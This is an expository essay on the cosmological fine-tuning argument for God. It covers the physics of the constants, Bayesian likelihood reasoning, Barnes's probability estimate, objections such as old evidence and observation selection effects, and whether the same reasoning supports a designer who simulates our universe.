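# Fine-Tuning Arguments for God and the Simulation Hypothesis

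## Fine-tuned constants, evidence and simulated universes

The fine-tuning argument uses modern physics to argue that God exists. Several physical constants that current theories don't predict, and some conditions in the universe's first moments, seem to lie within the narrow ranges that permit life. Defenders of the argument say that this would be very improbable if nobody had designed the universe, and much less improbable if God had. They conclude that fine-tuning is evidence for God.

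Several philosophers have replied that a designer need not be God. If someone is running our universe as a computer simulation, they may have chosen physical constants that let life appear, and fine-tuning might support the existence of a programmer as well as it supports that of a deity. Whether it does depends partly on the physics and partly on how one weighs evidence between hypotheses.

### Laws, constants and initial conditions

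In *Cosmological fine-tuning*, Lewis, Barnes and Goff (2025) divide a physical theory of the universe into laws, initial conditions and constants. A law describes how things change, and an initial condition describes their state at some starting time. To predict an eclipse, for example, an astronomer needs the law of gravity and the positions, speeds and masses of the Sun, Earth and Moon on some date. A constant is a number in a law, such as the mass of the electron, that physicists can measure but cannot calculate from the theory. Lewis and colleagues count 31 constants and initial conditions in the current standard theories, 25 from particle physics and 6 from cosmology. They leave out the speed of light and three other constants that only fix the units of measurement, because changing those would give a scale model of the same universe.

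Physicists can change the constants in their equations and calculate what sort of universe would result. In the 1970s they began doing this to see whether life could arise, and in many of the universes they calculated, it could not. "Fine-tuning for life" means that life depends on constants, laws or early conditions that lie within a small part of their possible range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* entry points out that the term does not imply a tuner. A universe is life-permitting if its laws, constants and early conditions allow life to arise.

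The fine-tuning claim is easy to overstate. Barnes (2011), in *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Intelligent Life*, notes that it does not imply that our universe is the best possible one for life, or that carbon is the only possible basis for it. There is also no agreed definition of life, but this is less of a problem than it may seem, because in most of the lifeless universes matter never forms anything complicated.

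### Three examples

Atomic nuclei consist of protons and neutrons. In MeV, the energy unit that particle physicists use for mass, the proton's mass is 938.3 and the neutron's is 939.6. The difference is 1.29 MeV, or about 0.14 per cent. It matters because a particle can decay on its own only if the products have less total mass than it does. An electron has a mass of 0.51 MeV, so a proton and an electron together are lighter than a neutron. A neutron outside a nucleus can therefore decay into a proton and an electron, and it usually does so within about a quarter of an hour.

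If the mass gap between the neutron and the proton shrank by about 0.8 MeV, a hydrogen atom (one proton and one electron) would outweigh a neutron and would turn into one. Adams (2019), in *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe*, puts the limit at a down quark about 1 MeV lighter than ours (quarks are the particles inside protons and neutrons), and notes that our universe is close to it. Lewis and colleagues get the same result by lowering the masses of all the fundamental particles together. After about a minute, such a universe contains only neutrons, so it has no atoms and no chemistry.

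Widening the gap causes a different problem. Neutrons normally survive inside a nucleus because the forces holding it together add about 10 MeV to the energy that decay requires. If the gap were larger than that, neutrons would decay even there, and hydrogen would be the only stable element. The only chemistry would be hydrogen atoms pairing up to form hydrogen gas. Our universe has 251 stable isotopes. The gap can therefore lie between roughly 0.5 and 10 MeV. This range is small compared with particle masses of nearly 1,000 MeV, but fairly large compared with the gap itself.

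The cosmological constant measures the energy of empty space. A positive value drives space apart, and astronomers have known since 1998 that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. This energy now makes up about 70 per cent of the universe's total energy. Quantum theory describes space as full of fields that have some energy even where there are no particles, and the natural estimate of that energy exceeds the observed value by a factor of about 10¹²⁰. *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Life* (Barnes, 2021) shows that the estimate is still too large by a factor of 10⁵⁵ even when it counts only well-understood fields at energies that experiments have already explored. To match the observed value, positive and negative contributions from unrelated fields have to cancel almost perfectly, and no known law requires them to do so.

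Lewis and colleagues allow that life might still appear if the cosmological constant were ten or a hundred times larger. If it were much larger than that, space would expand too fast for gravity to gather matter into galaxies. The universe would be a thin gas of hydrogen and helium in which, as Barnes puts it, nothing ever happens except an occasional collision between particles. A negative constant would make the universe collapse instead. If its magnitude were what the well-understood fields suggest, the collapse would occur about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds after the big bang.

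The cosmological constant may not be constant. In *Big Mysteries Survey*, Afshordi, Halper and colleagues (2026) polled 1,675 readers of *Physics Magazine* and members of the American Physical Society. Slightly more of them attributed the accelerating expansion to an energy that changes over time (25.9 per cent) than to a true constant (24.0 per cent). Whether it is constant makes little difference to fine-tuning, because a changing energy needs a field of its own and something must still cancel the unwanted energy of empty space.

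The last example is an initial condition. The early universe was almost perfectly smooth, and its density varied from place to place by only about 2 parts in 100,000. Cosmologists call this number Q. They can measure it because radiation released almost 400,000 years after the big bang still fills the sky and carries an imprint of these variations. The denser patches pulled in more matter and grew into galaxies.

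If Q were below about one part in a million, gas would gather too thinly to cool and form stars, and the energy of empty space would eventually scatter it. A larger Q makes galaxies form earlier and makes them denser. Their density rises with the cube of Q, so a Q ten times larger makes galaxies a thousand times denser, and passing stars then pull planets out of their orbits. At still higher values, most matter ends up in black holes. Cosmologists think the ripples came from inflation, a burst of extremely fast expansion in the first instant, but this does not remove the puzzle. In a simple model that Adams works through, a number that theorists would expect to be about 1 has to be around 10⁻¹⁴ to give the observed Q.

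### How far physicists agree

Lewis and Barnes, both astrophysicists, wrote the physics half of their 2025 review and agree in it that almost all the alternative universes are too simple for life. They disagree about the explanation. Lewis favours a multiverse, a large collection of universes whose constants differ, and Barnes favours God. Goff, a philosopher, proposes a God of limited power. The scientists Barnes listed in the earlier review as accepting fine-tuning are similarly divided, so accepting it does not commit anyone to a designer. They include Stephen Hawking, Roger Penrose and Steven Weinberg as well as John Polkinghorne, a physicist who became an Anglican priest. Outright denial of fine-tuning is rarer. The particle physicist Victor Stenger argued that some form of life would arise in most universes with laws like ours, and Barnes wrote the earlier review largely to rebut him.

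In the poll by Afshordi and colleagues, 26.0 per cent of respondents said that the values of the constants are brute facts that need no further explanation. Another 19.9 per cent chose the multiverse, 15.7 per cent some principle that fixes the values, and 8.9 per cent an intelligent designer. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi 2025) reports an earlier poll that put a similar question to people attending a 2024 conference. Of the 85 who returned the form, 33 per cent chose brute facts, 24 per cent the multiverse and 3 per cent (two people) a designer. Neither sample is random, and neither poll measured how many physicists think the life-permitting range is narrow, because both asked what explains the constants. Neither listed a simulation among the answers, so a respondent who suspected one would have had to tick "intelligent designer" or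 "other".

Adams makes the most detailed case for a wide range. He agrees that the constants must lie within limits but disputes how tight those limits are. He argues in part that earlier writers changed only one number at a time. If Q rises to about 10⁻², the highest value that Adams thinks habitable, galaxies form so early that the cosmological constant can be about 10¹⁰ times larger than ours. Raising the amount of ordinary matter relative to radiation allows the cosmological constant to be larger by up to another factor of 10¹².

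Adams also drops requirements that turned out to be unnecessary. In his calculations, stars still work normally if the strong nuclear force is slightly stronger and pairs of protons stick together. Their centres are cooler, at about 1 million degrees compared with the Sun's 15 million, but they don't burn out at once, as physicists used to say they would. Dropping this requirement and a similar one about a weaker force lets the strength of the force vary by a factor of about a thousand, instead of only 15 per cent either way. Adams compares this with tuning a radio to an FM station, which takes more precision, at one part in 500.

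Adams mostly measures the permitted range of a constant against its observed value, a kind of comparison Barnes had criticised years before in response to Stenger. A dart that lands 3 millimetres from the centre of the board could have landed twice as far out and still hit the bullseye, but to judge the throw, one compares the bullseye with everywhere the dart could have gone. The Higgs vacuum expectation value, which sets the masses of the fundamental particles, could be up to five times larger before complex nuclei fall apart. Yet theory allows it to be enormously larger, and Lewis and colleagues put the permitted part at less than one part in 10¹⁶ of the whole. The two figures are compatible because the first compares the permitted range with the observed value, and the second compares it with the full range that theory allows.

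The physics is less disputed than the choice of probability distribution, and Adams acknowledges that nobody knows how probable the different values are. The cosmological constant shows how much this choice matters. If every energy density from zero up to the natural estimate is equally probable, even Adams's most generous limit leaves a life-permitting share of about one part in 10¹⁰⁰. If every power of ten is equally probable instead, the share may be quite large, depending on the smallest value included in the range. Estimates of the total improbability of a life-permitting universe are subject to the same uncertainty.

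### Weighing evidence with Bayes' theorem

Physicists reason the same way about questions that don't involve religion. In Ptolemy's astronomy, the Sun and the planets all circle the Earth, yet Venus never appears more than 47 degrees from the Sun. Ptolemy could account for this by tying part of Venus's motion to the line between the Earth and the Sun, but as Barnes says, nothing else in the model justifies that assumption. A model in which Venus circles the Sun doesn't need the assumption.

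Barnes puts the point in terms of likelihood, which is how probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true. Suppose a theory allows some number to lie anywhere in a range of width R, with every value equally probable, and only values in a slice of width Δ fit what we observe. The theory's likelihood is then multiplied by Δ/R, so the more exact the value it needs, the lower its likelihood.

Likelihoods alone do not settle what to believe. The prior probability of a hypothesis is its probability before one takes the evidence into account, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. Bayes' theorem connects them, and its simplest form uses odds. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and evidence E:

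P(H₁ given E) / P(H₂ given E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(E given H₁) / P(E given H₂)

The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone first thinks H₁ is a thousand times less probable than H₂, so the prior odds are 1 to 1,000. They then find evidence that is a million times more probable if H₁ is true than if H₂ is true. The posterior odds are 1/1,000 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 to 1 in favour of H₁.

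Somebody else who starts with prior odds of 1 to a billion and meets the same evidence ends with odds of 1 to 1,000, and should still think H₁ almost certainly false. Both people can agree that the evidence strongly favours H₁, because that depends only on the likelihood ratio. The posterior probability of H₁ also depends on the prior. A fine-tuning argument could therefore succeed completely in showing that the evidence favours God and still leave God improbable.

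The odds also compare only H₁ and H₂. Odds of 1,000 to 1 give H₁ a probability of 99.9 per cent if these are the only candidates. If a third hypothesis predicts the evidence just as well as H₁, the evidence doesn't change the odds between those two, however strongly it favours H₁ over H₂.

### God, nature and simulators

Theism is the view that an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being exists and made the universe, so Goff's God of limited power does not count as theism. Naturalism is the view that the natural world is all there is. The simulation hypothesis is the claim that our universe is a computer simulation. The simulators are the beings who made and run it, and a base universe is one that is not simulated.

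The simulation hypothesis is compatible with both naturalism and theism. Natural beings in a natural base universe could be running our world on a computer, or God could have made the base universe and its inhabitants could have written the program. When fine-tuning is the evidence, the useful alternative to God or a simulator is therefore a natural universe that nobody simulates.

Cosmologists have not taken the simulation hypothesis very seriously as an answer to fine-tuning. In the 2025 review, Lewis imagines a graduate student in a higher dimension choosing laws that give interesting results, and reports that most cosmologists regard such ideas as "quirky". Philosophers have given the hypothesis more attention, largely because of Nick Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument, which does not rest on fine-tuning.

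In *Précis of Reality+*, the philosopher David Chalmers states the simulation hypothesis as the claim that we are living in a lifelong virtual world. He also lists reasons simulated people might never be common, including that conscious simulated beings may be impossible. Since we are conscious, if no computation can produce consciousness, then we are not computations, and the simulation hypothesis in its usual form is false whatever the constants are. (People with biological brains wired into a virtual world, as in *The Matrix*, would be a different case.) Using fine-tuning as evidence for simulators therefore assumes that computer systems can be conscious. Chalmers argues that they can, but this is contested in the philosophy of mind.

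How much the simulators simulate also matters. They might compute an entire universe from its early conditions, letting galaxies, stars and organisms develop under fixed laws. The constants would then determine whether life could arise, and a simulator who set the energy of empty space too high would get thin gas and no inhabitants. Or they might run what Chalmers calls a local simulation, which would need much less computing power. This could cover the Earth and its surroundings, or just a few minds and what they perceive, with distant galaxies filled in only as far as somebody looks. But its inhabitants would exist because the simulators put them there, whatever constants appeared in their physics books. The simulators could even supply constants that, taken at face value, make life impossible.

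## The fine-tuning argument for God, premise by premise

### What the argument concludes

The fine-tuning argument comes in several forms, which support different conclusions. The simplest compares two likelihoods. If "life" stands for the fact that a life-permitting universe exists, the claim is that

P(life given God) > P(life given no designer)

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science who criticizes the argument, sees this inequality as its core. If the inequality holds, the existence of life is evidence for God over an undesigned universe.

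Neither probability has to be high. *The Fine-Tuning Argument*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame, describes a jar that holds either 10 or 1,000 numbered ping-pong balls, from which someone randomly draws number 3. The chance of this is only 1 in 10 if the jar holds ten balls, but it is 1 in 1,000 if the jar holds a thousand, so the draw favours ten balls by a factor of 100. The philosopher Michael Rota argues similarly that even if the probability that God would make a life-permitting universe were one in a billion, the fine-tuning argument would still be strong, because the probability of life without a designer is so much lower than that.

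The full Bayesian form multiplies the ratio of these two likelihoods by the prior odds of God against no designer. Only this form can show that God probably exists, and only if the prior for God is not too small. Richard Swinburne, a British philosopher of religion, uses both forms. He calls his fine-tuning argument "C-inductive", meaning that it adds to the probability that God exists, which requires only the inequality. To show that God probably exists, he also needs a prior, which he defends by arguing that theism is a simple hypothesis.

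The American philosopher Robin Collins argues that life strongly supports theism over the hypothesis of a single, undesigned universe. He adds that people believed in God, and had other reasons to, before anyone knew about fine-tuning. This matters because it is easy to invent a hypothesis that fits the evidence perfectly. In *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing*, Barnes (2017) takes any theory T and adds to it the statement that the universe permits life. The new theory makes life certain, so its likelihood is 1. But its prior is only P(T) × P(life given T), because it is true only if T is true and the universe also permits life. Its posterior is therefore the same as T's. Similarly, defining the designer as a being that wants life and can produce it raises the likelihood to 1 but lowers the prior.

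At the other extreme, the hypothesis is only that a designer exists. Collins (2008), in *Clarifying the Case for Cosmic Design*, agrees with a critic, Paul Draper, that fine-tuning gives no reason to believe in such a "generic" designer.

William Lane Craig, another defender, argues by elimination. He holds that fine-tuning is due to physical necessity, chance or design, and he rejects the first two, which leaves design. This form of the argument concludes outright that there is a designer, but it doesn't identify the designer, and it fails if there is a fourth possible explanation.

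The most detailed version comes from Barnes, in *A Reasonable Little Question*. Its main argument has four steps:

1. If evidence is much more probable given one theory than given another, it strongly favours the first theory.
2. Given naturalism, the probability of a life-permitting universe is vanishingly small.
3. Given theism, it is not vanishingly small.
4. So the existence of a life-permitting universe strongly favours theism over naturalism.

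These steps include no prior, so they cannot show that God probably exists. The philosopher Neil Manson defends people who stop at step 3 because they think nobody can estimate what God would create. On their view, the likelihood ratio cannot be given a value, so neither the likelihood form nor the Bayesian form of the argument can be used. Most of the technical work, however, is on step 2.

### The kind of probability involved

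Step 2 needs a sense of "probability" in which the constants of nature can be improbable. Physical probability is the kind that laws of nature supply, such as the chance in quantum theory that a radioactive atom will decay in the next hour. On the usual view, the constants can't be improbable in this sense, because they are part of the laws. Something is physically possible only if the laws allow it, so any other constants are physically impossible. The constants of any universe, habitable or not, therefore have a physical probability of 1 in that universe. This wouldn't hold if a deeper law let a random process in the early universe set the constants, but fine-tuning calculations don't assume such a process.

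Logical probability is no easier to use. A constant could logically be any real number, and there is no obvious way to spread probability over an infinite range.

Recent accounts therefore often use epistemic probability, which measures how strongly someone with certain information should expect something. Barnes uses a slightly different notion, in which probability measures how strongly one proposition supports another, regardless of what anyone believes. On either account, a defender has to explain why someone who did not know that life exists should not expect life-permitting constants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons. First, the actual values show no clear pattern, so elegance and simplicity don't favour them. Second, particle physicists' usual expectations point to very different values for the cosmological constant and the mass of the Higgs particle. Neither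 reason determines an exact probability distribution, but a defender can say that any distribution consistent with both will make life improbable.

Hans Halvorson, a philosopher of physics, objects that physical laws determine how probable each set of initial conditions is, and that no account of the universe's origin can change this. In his example, an urn holds 1 yellow ball and 99 purple ones, and the probability of drawing yellow is 0.01 however the balls got there.

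Barnes replies that the contents of the urn don't determine how someone picks a ball. Suppose there is an even chance that the picker ignores colour, and that a picker who does care is equally likely to want yellow or purple. If the urn is transparent, a picker who cares always gets the colour they want. The probability of yellow is then ½ × 0.01 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0, or about 0.25, and someone who sees a yellow ball come out should be 98 per cent sure that the picker wanted yellow. If the urn is so deep and dark that nobody can choose, the probability of yellow is 0.01 again. So the probability depends on what the picker might want and be able to do, whether the picker is a person, God or a programmer.

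### From 31 constants to 1 in 10¹³⁶

According to naturalism, explanations end with the ultimate laws of nature. Barnes would therefore like to consider all the ways a physical universe could have been, and ask whether ours is what one would expect if naturalism were true. He calls this the Big Question. Nobody can answer it directly, because it covers every possible mathematical law, including laws that need mathematics nobody has invented yet. Barnes instead asks a Little Question, in which he keeps the equations of current physics and varies only their 31 constants.

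This may be like looking for lost keys only under the lamppost because the rest of the street is dark, a problem that Barnes calls the Lamppost Worry. He answers that the bias helps naturalism, because universes with our laws resemble one known to contain life and so should permit life more often than universes picked at random. Physicists have also looked at some other laws. Matter would not clump together if gravity were repulsive, and there would be no stable atoms if electromagnetism worked without quantum mechanics. Barnes says that nobody has yet found laws that permit life without any fine-tuning. This supports his view, but he admits that the search has been limited and unsystematic.

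The next step is to give each constant a probability distribution. If naturalism is true, nothing deeper than the ultimate laws could favour one value over another. Barnes takes his distributions from ordinary physics. To infer a constant from data with Bayes' theorem, physicists need a prior for its possible values, which they choose without assuming anything about God.

Constants with physical units, such as masses, have an upper limit at the Planck scale. A single particle with a mass above about 2 × 10⁻⁸ kilograms, the Planck mass, would be a black hole. To describe it, physicists would need a quantum theory of gravity, which they don't have, so current theories apply only below that mass. Energy densities have a similar limit, the Planck density. Barnes treats all values between the limits as equally probable. Physicists usually expect constants that are pure numbers to have values not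 too far from 1. Barnes gives values below 1 a total probability of one half, and makes those near 1 more probable than those near 0.

Only five constants enter the final figure: the cosmological constant, the Higgs vacuum expectation value, and the couplings of the up quark, the down quark and the electron. A particle's mass is proportional to its coupling, which is a pure number, multiplied by the Higgs value.

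| Constant | Assumed range | Part that may permit life | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological constant | From minus the Planck density to plus the Planck density, all values equally probable | Within 10⁻⁹⁰ of the Planck density on either side of zero | 10⁻⁹⁰ |
| Higgs value, squared | From zero to the Planck mass squared, all values equally probable | Between 6 × 10⁻³⁵ and 10⁻³³ of the maximum | 10⁻³³ |
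| Couplings of the up quark, down quark and electron | Values near 1 most probable | Below 3 × 10⁻⁵, 7 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵ respectively | 10⁻¹³ |

The last factor is the product of the three limits, which comes to 8.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, rounded up. Barnes treats the constants as independent and multiplies:

10⁻⁹⁰ × 10⁻³³ × 10⁻¹³ = 10⁻¹³⁶

Several of his choices make the result larger than it might have been. His range for the cosmological constant extends to universes that collapse or stop forming structure after one second. This is far more lenient than even Adams's most generous limit, which left a share of about one part in 10¹⁰⁰. Barnes also leaves out the neutrino masses, which would have contributed another factor of 10⁻³³. A universe with massless neutrinos could still permit life, and physicists don't know for certain how neutrinos get their mass. He sets aside the amounts of ordinary and dark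 matter because no accepted theory explains them. The strengths of the electromagnetic and strong forces are close enough to 1 that they would hardly change the total.

Other choices make the result smaller. Barnes gives equal probability to equal ranges of the square of the Higgs value, because quantum effects add to the square an amount comparable to its maximum. If he had used the value itself, the Higgs factor would have been about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ and the total about 10⁻¹²⁰. The box formed by the separate limits also leaves out some combinations that may be habitable. Mass depends on the coupling multiplied by the Higgs value, so a larger Higgs value can make up for smaller couplings. Allowing for this would raise the total, but by far less than a hundred powers of ten.

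The choice of distribution for the cosmological constant matters much more, because that constant supplies two-thirds of the exponent. Barnes rules out the assumption that every power of ten is equally probable, because zero is an allowed value and there are infinitely many powers of ten between zero and any positive number. A smallest permitted value would solve the problem, but current physics does not provide one, so somebody would have to assume it. Collins warns more generally against changing the variable to get a better answer. Quantum theory predicts the strength of the electron's magnetism to about one part in a billion, and a suitably chosen variable would make even that success look trivial.

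Barnes also does not think that the current equations are final. A deeper theory might reduce or increase the fine-tuning, and he argues that these possibilities cancel out until someone has such a theory. If that theory had no adjustable constants, the Little Question would disappear, but one could still ask why those laws hold and not others. If cosmologists agreed on a multiverse model, he would vary its constants and repeat the calculation, but they have not. The figure of 10⁻¹³⁶ is therefore the probability of life if naturalism is true and the equations of current physics are the ultimate laws.

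### Infinite ranges

Barnes's limits at the Planck scale also respond to an older objection. McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001), in *Probabilities and the Fine‐Tuning Argument*, deny that a narrow life-permitting range shows that life is improbable. If a constant could be any positive number, with no value more probable than another, every interval one unit wide would have the same probability. There are infinitely many such intervals, so their probabilities would add up to zero if each were zero and to infinity otherwise. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so no such distribution exists (it cannot be normalised). Treating all values alike anyway would mean giving every finite range a probability of zero.

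The width of the range would then stop mattering. Pruss (2005), in *Fine- and coarse-tuning, normalizability, and probabilistic reasoning*, discusses a constant that has to lie between 1.000 and 1.001 for life to exist. If life could instead exist at any value between 0.001 and 10 million, the range would be ten billion times wider, but it would still be a finite part of an infinite line and so have a probability of zero. An argument from "coarse-tuning" would be as good as one from fine-tuning, which seems absurd.

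Jeffrey Koperski, a philosopher of science, argues that defenders of fine-tuning can accept this result more easily than it seems. Pruss also accepts coarse-tuning arguments as rational. He questions countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of separate outcomes is the sum of their probabilities. Without this rule, every unit interval can have a probability of zero while the whole line has a probability of 1. But this reply makes the physics almost irrelevant, because if any finite range supports the argument, it no longer matters that physicists have found the life-permitting ranges to be narrow.

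A recent defence allows the width to affect the probability. In *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation* (2025), Roberto Fumagalli examines the claim that fine-tuning is much less probable by chance than on other hypotheses. The blog post *New Peer-Reviewed Paper Defends Cosmic Fine-Tuning Argument* (2026) summarises his replies to the objection, one of which uses infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. With infinitesimal probabilities, Pruss's narrow range can be ten billion times less probable than his wide one. But both probabilities would still be infinitesimal, so coarse-tuning would remain impressive.

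Collins avoids the problem by considering only the finite range of values for which physicists can tell whether life could exist. Barnes uses the Planck scale to set a finite range for constants with units. For pure numbers, he drops the assumption that all values are equally probable, because a distribution that falls off quickly enough can cover an infinite range and still add up to 1.

Barnes also argues that the objection, if sound, would undermine more than fine-tuning arguments. To calculate how probable any data are, given a theory with adjustable constants, physicists have to average over the constants' possible values. Without a proper distribution over those values, they could not calculate the probability of a planet's orbit or a collider result either.

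This is less decisive than it sounds. Barnes acknowledges that physicists can often measure a constant using a prior that does not add up to 1, because only values close to the measured one matter. They need a proper distribution when they test whole theories against each other. Physicists could therefore still make many of their measurements without the distributions Barnes relies on. The Planck scale is also where current theories stop working, and it is not obvious that constants cannot lie beyond it. Barnes replies that a constant exists only within its theory, so it is no longer possible where the theory breaks down. This reply is enough for the Little Question, which takes the theories as given, but it does not supply a finite range for the Big Question.

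### Evidence that everyone already had

Suppose the calculation is correct. People knew that the universe permits life long before anyone could do it, and this causes trouble for Bayesians. If someone is already certain of a piece of evidence, its probability is 1 whichever hypothesis they consider. The likelihood ratio is then 1 as well, and the posterior is the same as the prior. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed this out in 1980 as a difficulty for Bayesian reasoning in general, and philosophers call it the problem of old evidence. (It is a separate matter that nobody could have observed a lifeless universe.)

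The usual solution in this debate is to imagine a reasoner who does not yet know that life exists, and to ask what that reasoner should expect. This reasoner's prior is called an ur-prior. Collins, who defends the fine-tuning argument, and Bradley Monton, who criticises it, both use ur-priors. The inequality and the Bayesian formula then keep their original form, and life counts as new evidence.

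Monton nevertheless finds the imagined reasoner rather strange. Someone who does not know that there is life cannot know that they are alive, and may not even know that they exist. It is hard to say what else they would know. Collins tries to make the situation less extreme by hiding only a few constants from the reasoner at a time, so that the reasoner can still know the laws, the initial conditions and all the other constants.

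Monton also points out that an ur-prior for God cannot draw on most of the reasons people give for believing in God. For example, the reasoner cannot use the Bible's accounts of Jesus, because knowing about them would mean knowing that life exists. The reasoner can still use arguments that don't depend on experience, such as the ontological argument, which tries to prove God's existence from the concept of God. Very general facts are allowed too, such as the existence of a universe, from which the cosmological argument starts. A theist whose confidence comes mainly from scripture or religious experience may therefore have to start with a much lower prior.

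Barnes thinks the problem of old evidence rests on a mistake. In his view, a probability is a relation between propositions, so a fact can have a low probability given a theory even when everyone knows the fact. Scientists routinely calculate the likelihood of data they have already collected, and Bayes' theorem gives the same answer regardless of the order of the evidence.

This changes less in practice than one might expect. Barnes still has to leave life out of the background information when he calculates the likelihood of life, or the answer would be 1 for him too. He also cannot put scripture into the prior, because scripture implies that life exists. A theist can add scripture afterwards as further evidence with its own likelihood, so religious evidence can still affect the final probability of God, as long as nobody counts it twice.

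### Stringent laws as new evidence

Roger White and John Roberts independently suggested another approach. They treat the existence of life as background knowledge, since it is something everyone knew. The new evidence is what physicists discovered, namely that the laws are "stringent", meaning that they permit life only if the constants are just right. If the laws were "lax", life could exist with many different constants. White claims that

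P(stringent laws given a designer and life) > P(stringent laws given no designer and life)

A small example shows why this might be true. Imagine only two possible sets of laws, each allowing 1,000 settings of the constants. The lax laws permit life at 500 of their settings and the stringent laws at one. If nobody designs the universe, all 2,000 combinations are equally probable. Of the 501 that permit life, only one has stringent laws. So someone who knows that life exists and believes there is no designer should assign stringent laws a probability of 1 in 501.

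Now suppose a designer tosses a coin to choose the laws and then picks a setting that permits life. The probability of stringent laws is one half. Learning that the laws are stringent favours this designer over no designer by a factor of about 250.

Jonathan Weisberg objects to the coin toss because a designer who wants life might just as well choose directly among the 501 life-permitting universes, without preferring any of them. The probability of stringent laws is then 1 in 501, the same as without a designer, so learning that the laws are stringent gives us no evidence for or against a designer.

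The disputed assumption in White's derivation is that stringent laws, considered apart from the existence of life, are not evidence against a designer. They are evidence against Weisberg's designer, because before we take life into account, their probability is 1 in 501 with this designer and 1 in 2 without one.

White's defenders could say that a designer would settle the laws first, or would prefer stringent ones. Weisberg anticipated this answer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we have little experience with cosmic designers and can hardly predict their preferences. But uncertainty about how a designer would choose does not by itself make the evidence worthless. Someone who thinks both methods of choosing are equally likely should put the probability of stringent laws, given a designer and life, at about one quarter. In the example, the evidence then still favours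 a designer by a factor of about 126.

Barnes argues instead that Weisberg leaves out the older evidence, the existence of life, which still has to count even if stringent laws add nothing. In the example, a designer who wants life makes it certain, while chance produces it in 501 of 2,000 cases, so life favours the designer by a factor of about four. The factor would be 1,000 if all the possible laws were stringent, but half of them are lax.

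Barnes emphasises that physicists have not found any lax laws. His answer to Weisberg is therefore only as strong as his answer to the Lamppost Worry, because both depend on what the unexplored laws are like.

### Steps that apply to any designer

In Barnes's main argument, God appears only in step 3 and in the conclusion. Step 1 is a general rule about evidence. Step 2 compares the life-permitting values of the constants with the values they could have had, and that calculation does not depend on who might have chosen them. The same is true of the replies about infinite ranges and of the ur-prior solution. White's inequality includes a designer, but the designer does not have to be all-powerful or good. If these steps work for God, someone who thinks we live in a simulation can use them too. Barnes himself compares the two cases in his reply to Halvorson. He says that he picks whatever initial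 conditions he likes when he runs computer simulations of universes, and that God could do the same.

The figure of 10⁻¹³⁶ applies only to a natural, unsimulated universe. Barnes treats all values of the constants alike because, under naturalism, nothing is more fundamental than the ultimate laws. In a simulated universe, the constants would depend on a program and the people who wrote it, so they would not be ultimate.

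The remaining steps do depend on who the designer is. They include the probability that this designer would make a life-permitting universe and the designer's prior probability. White's version also needs an assumption about how the designer chooses laws, which God and a programmer might do differently. Monton's restriction on the prior applies to simulators as well. Living things build computers, so a reasoner who does not know that life exists cannot know that anyone has ever run a simulation.

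## Does it matter that we could only observe a universe with life?

Sober, whose inequality opened the previous section, argues that the fine-tuning argument ignores an observation selection effect, which is a bias in evidence that arises because observers could have seen only some of the possible outcomes. Nobody could have observed a universe without life, and he thinks that once we allow for this, fine-tuning does not support a designer. This is known as the anthropic objection.

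### A net that catches only large fish

Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, explains the objection with a story from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone wants to know whether the fish in a pond are mostly large or mostly small. They throw in a net that always brings up exactly one fish, but has holes that small fish would slip through. They catch a large fish. They would have caught a large one whichever size was more common, so the catch isn't evidence that the fish are mostly large.

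Sober treats our existence like the holes in the net. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, the selection effect is that "we exist, and if we exist, the constants must be right". He adds this statement to the background information on both sides and compares

P(right constants given a designer and the selection effect)

with

P(right constants given no designer and the selection effect)

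The statement already implies that the constants permit life, so both probabilities are 1 and the evidence favours neither hypothesis. It then doesn't matter how narrow the life-permitting range is, or whether Barnes's figure of 10⁻¹³⁶ is correct.

### The firing squad

The philosopher John Leslie gave the best-known reply. A prisoner faces a firing squad of twelve marksmen, all of them fire, and he survives. If each fired at random with an even chance of missing, he had about 1 chance in 4,000 of surviving, but if they all meant to miss, he was certain to survive. He would naturally conclude that they meant to miss. But he could not have observed his own death, so on Sober's reasoning he should take his survival for granted, and it then gives him no evidence about what the marksmen intended.

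Kotzen also points out that, oddly, the prisoner and a bystander watching the same volley would have to draw different conclusions from it. The bystander can conclude that the marksmen missed on purpose, because nothing guaranteed that the bystander would see a survivor.

Weisberg (2005), in *Firing Squads and Fine-Tuning*, argues that Sober includes too much in his background assumptions. The selection effect is only the conditional "if we exist, the constants must be right", which leaves open whether we exist. This conditional is true with or without a designer, so assuming it doesn't make the two likelihoods equal. Similarly, the prisoner should assume only that if he observes anything after the volley, he will observe that he is alive.

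Kotzen doubts that anyone can draw this line in a principled way. One fact about how somebody caught a fish is that they caught a large one. If they put that into the background too, the likelihood is 1 on every hypothesis, and no catch could ever be evidence of anything. He proposes putting nothing about the observation into the background and counting all of it as evidence. If E is what someone observed and I is the information about how they came to observe it, the comparison is between

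P(E and I given H₁) and P(E and I given H₂)

For Eddington's pond, this gives the same answer as Sober's method, because the fish don't influence the choice of net. Kotzen then adds an assistant who knows what is in the pond and brings the coarse net only if most of the fish are large. The coarse net is then evidence that most of the fish are large, although catching a large one adds nothing further. Sober's method leaves this evidence out because it treats the net as given. The prisoner's survival is also evidence that the marksmen meant to miss, since it is much more probable if they did. Kotzen says that our existence is evidence of a designer for the same reason. The ur-prior leads to the same result, because it also treats our existence as something we learn.

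Sober has replied that the two cases differ. The prisoner was alive before the volley, which did not guarantee that he would survive it, so he can take the earlier fact as background and treat his survival as new information. Nobody was alive before the constants had their values. At any earlier time when we existed, the constants already allowed life, and they don't change.

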